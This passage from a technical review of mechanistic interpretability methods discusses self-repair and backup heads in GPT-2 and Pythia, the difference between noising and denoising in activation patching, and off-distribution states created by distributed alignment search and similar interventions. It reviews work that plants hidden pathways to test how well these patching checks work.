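They then compared models of different sizes after removing the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, from each. Pythia-410M fully compensated, and its logit difference rose slightly. Pythia-12B's logit difference still fell by about 0.38. The heads that suppress the answer normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so weakening their suppression can recover less in the larger model. On this task, at least, a small ablation effect is weaker evidence of unimportance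 in a small model than in a large one.

### Whether backups switch on

Removing a component compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on when another component fails from one that responds in proportion to how much signal is missing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes the implication of the word "backup" that such a component stays idle until another one fails.

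They changed the signal gradually in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. A strength $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal from a matched statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much later parts of the network, such as single neurons, contributed to the answer. If a part responds in proportion, its contribution follows a straight line:

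$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the component opposes the signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. They conclude that in apparent self-repair, removing a component only weakens opposition that was already present in the normal run.

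Another experiment on the IOI circuit fits this account. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) scaled down the three name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter. The average size of the backup heads' outputs rose almost linearly, to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and finally 1.150 times normal, with no sign of a threshold. With the name movers fully removed, the eight backup heads together contributed 1.11 more to the logit difference than before. The other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, contributed 1.17 more, so over half of the change came from heads that nobody had labelled as backups.

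This doesn't prove that every compensating component works the same way. Averages over many prompts can look smooth even if a head switches on abruptly in each one. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their 81 parts because they promote or suppress truth-related words, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Still, "backup" is best read as a description of what happens under ablation, not of the head's purpose.

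### AND and OR

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show how the direction of patching determines which components a researcher finds. In both, components A and B feed component C, which produces the output. C needs both inputs in the AND circuit and at least one in the OR circuit. In the table, 1 means that a component has its clean value or that the output is correct.

| Experiment | A | B | Output of A AND B | Output of A OR B |
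|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising just one of the inputs, A or B, breaks the AND circuit but leaves the OR circuit working. Denoising just one of them restores the OR circuit but not the AND circuit. Noising C breaks either circuit, and denoising C restores either one. A researcher who only noises will miss both inputs of an OR, and one who only denoises will miss both inputs of an AND.

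Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an OR gate, and heads that depend on earlier heads to an AND gate. Backups are usually imperfect in practice. If a head adds $X$ and its backups restore $0.7X$, noising the head still shows an effect of $0.3X$, which may be noticeable when $X$ is large.

### Noising, denoising and the interaction between them

For components that are neither a clean AND nor a clean OR, the difference between the two directions can be measured. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive it from four runs. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $M$ the component. Write $Y(a)$ for the metric in an ordinary run on $a$, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the metric when the model runs on $a$ but $M$ has its value from $a'$. Then

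$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')),$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus INT. For either input of the AND circuit, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the OR circuit it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive value means that the component contributes more when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a negative value means that it contributes less. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, a name that Pearl gave to what denoising measures.)

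The residual stream makes some interaction almost inevitable. At the point where $M$ writes, the stream is the sum of $M$'s output, $h$, and everything that bypasses $M$, which we can call $r$. Patching $M$ changes $h$ and leaves $r$ alone, but later layers read only the sum. If $\Psi$ is the function they compute from it, and primes mark values from the corrupted prompt, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \Psi(r+h) - \Psi(r'+h) - \Psi(r+h') + \Psi(r'+h').$$

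Both patches change the stream by the same amount, $\delta_M = h - h'$, but from starting points that differ by $\delta_B = r - r'$. If $\Psi$ were linear, the starting point wouldn't matter and INT would be zero. Softmaxes, MLPs and normalisation make it curved. Integrating the second derivative between the four states gives

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert,$$

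where $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives, and the maximum is over the region between the four states.

This is why interactions shrink when the two prompts are similar. Take $\Psi(z) = z^2$ with $r' = h' = 1$. If the clean prompt raises both numbers by 1, the denoising effect is 9 − 4 = 5 and the noising effect is 16 − 9 = 7, so INT is 2. If it raises both by 0.5, the effects are 2.25 and 2.75, so INT is 0.5. Halving the changes roughly halved the effects but divided the interaction by four.

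Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The names are swapped | 0.919 |
| Greater-than (years) | GPT-2 small | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
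| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than (years) | GPT-2 XL | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

They attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. However, the number of changed words is a poor guide to this, since the greater-than prompts differ in only two digits. INT depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is, so measuring it is safer than guessing it from the wording.

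Benchmarks can also hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on compiled transformers like the one in Miller and colleagues' example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models. A method's success on these models is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle interactions in a trained language model.

### Which heads each direction misses

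The two rankings are wrong in different places. The table shows averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts for some of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Each corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. Ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Type | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
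| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

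Denoising misses some heads that other heads depend on. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only 5.5 of them there. As before, restoring these heads has no effect when the corrupted prompt has no "Mary" to copy.

Noising underrates heads whose work other heads can take over. Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising, and even the strongest name mover, head 9.9, drops from first to twelfth. Replacing the output of head 9.6, another name mover, raises the logit difference, which makes the head look harmful. The *MURANO* replication found that replacing it lowered the logit difference, so the sign of a name mover's noising effect can depend on the details of the experiment.

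Using very similar prompts makes the two rankings agree more closely, but can cause both to miss part of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. Keeping the broader corruption and running both noising and denoising is more informative, and INT can then be computed from the same four runs. Checking individual prompts also helps, since the denoising effect of 22 of the 26 circuit heads varied between prompts by more than its average size.

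### Removing groups of heads

INT measures how a head interacts with the rest of the model as a whole. To find out which other heads are responsible, researchers have to remove groups. If $E(A)$ is the noising effect of a group of heads $A$, then for two groups

$$E(A \cup B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B),$$

where $X$ is their cross-interaction. It is positive if removing one group makes the other matter more, and negative if it makes the other matter less. The inputs to an OR have a cross-interaction of 1, because removing either costs nothing and removing both costs 1. For an AND it is −1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT.

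With more than two components, every larger combination adds its own interaction term, so the sum of individual scores can be far from the group's actual effect. In the greater-than task, removing the second MLP lowered Vaidyanathan and colleagues' metric by 0.374, and removing the third lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

Cross-interactions also explain why replacing fewer heads did more damage on the IOI task. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their values from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. The smaller intervention had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

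Replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, compared with 4.75 for the circuit's heads and 3.68 for all heads together. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore about 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.5. While the circuit is intact, the other heads raise the logit difference. Once the circuit's heads have been replaced, the other heads push towards the wrong name, so replacing them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1. A circuit's importance can't be read as a share of the combined effect of all heads, since here that share would be 129%.

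Groups can also show which heads depend on each other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, previous token or induction head have negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads rely on the earlier ones. A cross-interaction can be positive without redundancy, so its sign has to be read together with the heads' individual effects. For example, the S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with the negative name movers. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that negative name mover 10.7 does, and a smaller harm counts as a positive change.

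If a head is a backup for the name movers, it should matter more once they are removed. Head 10.2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which are three of the four backups that behave most like name movers, the cross-interaction with the three name movers is at most 0.02 in size. All three have negative INT, so they do interact with something in the model, though apparently not with the heads they are supposed to replace.

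Wang and colleagues chose eight backup heads whose direct effect exceeded a threshold after they disabled the name movers, and called the number of heads arbitrary. A head can write more towards the answer after the knockout even if removing it matters no more than before, because later components can adjust as well. Of the eight cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report, those of heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four fifths of the total.

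### Finding backups by joint removal

Testing every combination is impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a set of components that the researcher already considers important. Their method, Conditional Co-Ablation, has four steps:

1. Choose the primary set, such as the three name movers.
2. Remove each other head on its own and record how the logits change.
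3. Remove the primary set, then remove each other head as well and record the further change.
4. Rank the heads by how much larger the second change is than the first.

The size of a change $v$ in the logits is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the clean run. This ignores shifts that affect every logit equally, which the softmax cancels, and gives most weight to tokens the model considers likely. It doesn't require the researcher to specify the right answer. For the 141 candidate heads, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the clean one, and captures their interactions with the whole primary set, including any that involve two or three name movers at once.

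Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking could recover the eight backup name movers. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Replacement | Removing one head at a time | Conditional Co-Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
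| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The advantage holds for all four replacements and comes from knowing which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues used other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

The redundancy is clear when the heads are removed together. Zeroing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28 from its starting value of 2.57, and zeroing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Zeroing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the two separate drops. This excess is the cross-interaction between the two groups.

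The top of the list can be unreliable even when the AUC is high. With zero ablation, only four of the first eight heads were labelled backups. The labels may partly explain this, because some of those heads interact little with the name movers. In a further test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the outputs of chosen heads at their normal values, so that those heads couldn't respond. The resulting drop was 0.57 for the eight labelled backups and 0.90 for the method's own first eight, so the method's choices include heads that take part in the repair.

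The method also depends on a good primary set, which it doesn't find itself. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. In tests with four types of head as the primary set, including the name movers, the scores averaged a rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did. The scores are useful for choosing candidates, but each candidate still needs its own test.

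Attention patterns can supply candidates too. Ranking heads by how much the final token attends to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96 without removing any heads. In the normal run, for example, backup head 10.6 gives that name an attention weight of 0.29 but adds only 0.07 directly to the logit difference. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21. The ranking works because researchers already know what name movers attend to, which Conditional Co-Ablation doesn't require.

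## Patches that create states the model never reaches

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant, but patching can also make a component seem to have a role it doesn't have. This can happen when a patch produces the predicted answer through a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary text. A patch can have this effect if it creates an off-distribution activation, an internal state unlike any that natural inputs produce. The risk is greatest when researchers replace only part of an activation and use an optimiser to choose which part.

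### Patching a direction

Researchers patch parts of activations because one head or layer often carries several kinds of information. Many of them suspect that a model stores each kind along its own direction in the activation vector, or in a subspace spanned by a few directions. To patch a single direction, given by a unit vector $v$, they change the activation's component along $v$ and leave the rest alone:

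$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\, v .$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the run that receives the patch and $h_s$ is the activation on the source prompt.

In the IOI task, for example, the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. This information has only two values, so one direction could encode it. Suppose we run the model on the sentence about John and Mary, and patch from a source prompt that swaps the first two names, so that the repeated name comes second. If $v$ encodes the position, patching along $v$ should make the model avoid the second name, "Mary", and answer "John".

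Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training:

1. Propose an algorithm that the model might follow, and pick one of its variables, such as the position of the repeated name.
2. For many pairs of prompts, work out what the algorithm would answer if that variable had its value from the source prompt.
3. Rotate both activations with a matrix $R$, swap the first $k$ coordinates, and rotate back. If $D$ is the matrix that selects those coordinates, the patched activation is $h' = R^\top\left((I - D)Rh + DRh_s\right)$.
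4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent, with the model's own weights fixed, until the patched model gives the answers from step 2.
5. Test the result on new pairs. The proportion of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The training objective depends only on the model's answers, so a direction that produces the right answers when patched scores well even if the model doesn't use it in ordinary runs.

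### Why a mixture of natural states can be unnatural

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with simple geometry how a patch can leave the natural region. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. One activation lies at the right-hand edge, at $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and another lies at the top, at $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is

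$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but no natural input produces the two together. Grant and colleagues extend the argument to nearly all shapes. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the patched axes, since only a box contains every mixture of its own points.

Patching a single head creates a mixture of this kind too, since the other heads in its layer keep their original outputs. (An average can also be unnatural, as mean ablation showed.)

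Grant and colleagues also compared altered activations with natural ones in language models. They tested DAS, sparse autoencoders (which rebuild an activation from a learned dictionary of features), and mean-difference patching (which adds the difference between the average activations of two classes). All three methods produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

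### Harmless and harmful divergence

A patch can move an activation outside its natural region without affecting later computation. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, any change $\delta$ in the null space of $W$ has no effect, because $W\delta = 0$ and so $W(h + \delta) = Wh$. A change can also be harmless if later layers use only part of what it alters. For example, if they respond only to a coordinate's sign, a patch that preserves the sign can give the coordinate an unusual size without any effect.

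Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in Grant and colleagues' terms, when it switches on a hidden pathway, a route that natural inputs leave inactive. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network outputs class A if the three units add up to more than zero. Class A has two natural states, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to a class B state should turn that state into class A.

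| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works through $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural states. The second works through $u_1$, which is also active for a natural A state. Someone who checked only the output would not see this difference.

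Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point between natural A states, and they note that the first patch then fails. The second patch also fails, because both patched states move to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two A states, where all three units are zero. The network may treat a point between two natural states differently from both of them, so this check can reject a patch that works through a familiar unit.

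A hidden pathway can also cause errors only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class to the network, which wins when a separate context input is large enough. For the first patched B state, the third class wins once that input exceeds 0.75, whereas natural states need more than 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only with small context inputs would miss the error.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can be used to control the model, but it undermines the claim that the model itself uses that direction.

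### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that DAS can find directions that work only through a hidden pathway. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input $x$ by way of three hidden values:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the signal. The hidden states for $x = 5$ and $x = 1$ are $(5,0,5)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Patching from the first state into the second along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $(2,2,0)$, which gives $(3,2,1)$ and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should give this output, but $h_3$ hasn't changed. The difference in $h_1$ determined the size of the patch, and the patch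 affected the output through $h_2$.

In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer lie in its null space and have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that encodes the position of the repeated name. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the learned direction that lay in the null space and patched again. For comparison, they repeated the test in the residual stream after layer 8, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference, where more than 100% means that the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.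 The last column shows how often the answer changed.

| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

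The direction in the stream keeps most of its effect, and it works by redirecting the name movers' attention. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helps the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything this MLP learned. They expect similar directions in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they recommend running DAS on the stream itself, since no earlier component can bypass a patch there.

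Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are common but object to calling them illusions. They argue that the null-space test would also reject correct directions, and illustrate this with $h_3$ in the small network. The direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$, which does. Using only the second part to patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8, which achieves 20% of the intended change.

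That result depends on the length of the vector. Scaling the second part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, removes the loss, because the patched state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues incorrectly say this scaling would increase the loss. However, the misleading direction also passes the scaled test. This network has only one output, so the relevant parts of both directions lie on the same line and the test can't distinguish them. It can distinguish directions better in a real MLP with 768 outputs. Wu and colleagues are still right that natural activations vary within the null space, so a direction the model uses may lie partly in it. Losing some effect in the test is therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof.

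Wu and colleagues also point out that the small network can be correctly described in more than one way. In rotated coordinates, it computes $x - x + x$, with two copies of the input and one term that cancels a copy. On this view, the patch changes a real copy that is normally cancelled. Makelov and colleagues had considered this interpretation, but they doubt that every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since random weights also produce the effect.

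The third disagreement is about the strength of the evidence. Wu and colleagues treat a change in 4.2% of answers as a null result. They add that the logit difference can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The change in the IOI experiment was much larger. The logit difference fell 46.7% from the model's usual value, to about 1.9, which made the right name only about 6 times as probable as the wrong one, down from more than 30 times.

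The criticism is stronger for a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it only had to produce one fixed answer.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, DAS reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. So neither group thinks GPT-2 small uses this MLP to pass on the position. They disagree about whether a patch that activates an unused route reveals something worth knowing about the model. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

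### Checking the distance from natural activations

One obvious safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. A researcher can use the distance to the nearest natural activation, or fit a flat surface to nearby natural activations and measure the distance to that surface, which is called the local-PCA distance. A third option, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how much natural activations vary in each direction:

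$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the natural average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, independently. Moving 5 from the average in the first direction gives a distance of 0.5, while moving 1 in the second gives a distance of 10.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes this check in a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library estimates $\Sigma$ from clean data and flags patched activations that are far from that data. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. Nadaf describes these labels only as plausible interpretations. The pernicious label is especially doubtful, because a patch that works through the model's normal route should also have a large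 effect. The check would also miss a hidden pathway that a small change in activations can trigger.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, we don't know which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so we can't tell how well a distance check works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

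Each planted pathway had 24 units in a layer after the patch. A unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to that layer's MLP at the last token and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any prompt in the benchmark. Every unit was therefore silent on those prompts, and the model's answers stayed the same. A patch that pushed $u \cdot x$ above $b$ would switch the unit on. There were four types of pathway:

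- **Silent:** the new units write directly to the output.
- **Hijack:** they drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron stays within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full activation patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. They compared each intervention's result when the pathways were on with its result when they were off. If the intervention gave the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism.

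They then tested whether distance could pick out these cases among all the successes. They measured this with AUC, the score used earlier for ranking backup heads, where 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and pathway types. On the agreement task, neither scored above 0.62. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 small but 0.28 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B.

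Scores below 0.5 mean that patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Discarding the patches farthest from natural activations could therefore remove mostly good evidence.

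### Testing what happens after the patch

Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at later layers, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC):

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the patched run. They leave out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the patched run, but clamp each of these neurons to its recorded range, one layer after another.
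3. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\right)}{\text{median natural } |\mathrm{LD}|}$$

For example, if a patched run has a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the natural median is 3, then HPC is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. Activity outside the natural ranges contributed an amount equal to the natural median logit difference.

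The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijack and distributed pathways in every model. Clamping returns the silent units to zero, which is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the successes, so these scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The in-range pathways are the harder case, and for these Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activation onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations before clamping it.

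| Model | Task | Nearest neighbour | Clamping | Surface, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
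| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helps in most cases, but on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B no method was reliably better than chance. Scores for a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU, the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

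### Training makes hidden pathways easier to find

The experiments support Makelov and colleagues' concern about DAS. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways present. Those pathways supplied most of the preference in 81% to 100% of the examples where DAS succeeded. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which activations varied most and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the gender examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the direction DAS has found.

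Adding a penalty to the training objective can help. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen penalised directions that caused unusual activity in later MLPs. On the gender task, with the same three types of pathway, the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS couldn't use the main directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the pathways, even with the penalty.

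Grant and colleagues tried a different training objective, which keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables. In a small artificial network, this reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that the objective doesn't specifically target harmful divergence. Liu and Chen's results also suggest that staying close to natural activations is not enough.

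### What happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted pathways, and on the IOI task in three of them. They counted the successful patches with an HPC above 1. Full activation patching produced none in any model. With mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, such patches made up at most 0.8% of successes on any task.

The exceptions came from restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. When DAS couldn't use the direction of greatest variation or the direction it had found without restrictions, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of its 71 on the gender task had an HPC above 1. All of these came from patches at the last token. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes under the same restriction had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because they can't confirm that the model never uses those routes, and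 later components may react to the clamping itself.

The low rates for standard patches are reassuring only for some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their natural ranges, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unusual. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions.

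### Comparing patches with similar drift

Researchers can also compare patches that move activations by similar amounts. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. Then they restored the residual stream at one position at a time.

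Restoring it at the line break just after the answer recovered part of the original confidence, but restoring it at the next token recovered effectively none. The interventions shifted the activations at both positions by similar amounts, and by no more than natural activations differ from one another. So a general disturbance from unusual activations doesn't explain why only one position had an effect.

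Kumaran and colleagues also moved the activation at the line break from one question to another. When they patched a high-confidence answer, an activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence more than an activation from another high-confidence answer did. This comparison is closer because both patches insert an activation from a different question at the same position, so it shows that the effect depends on the confidence of the source answer.

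Neither comparison rules out a hidden pathway that responds to confidence. Two activations can move equally far, but one may move in a direction that has no effect on later layers while the other may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Clamping later neurons to their ranges on natural high- and low-confidence answers would test for some of these pathways.

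## Testing an attention reading by intervention

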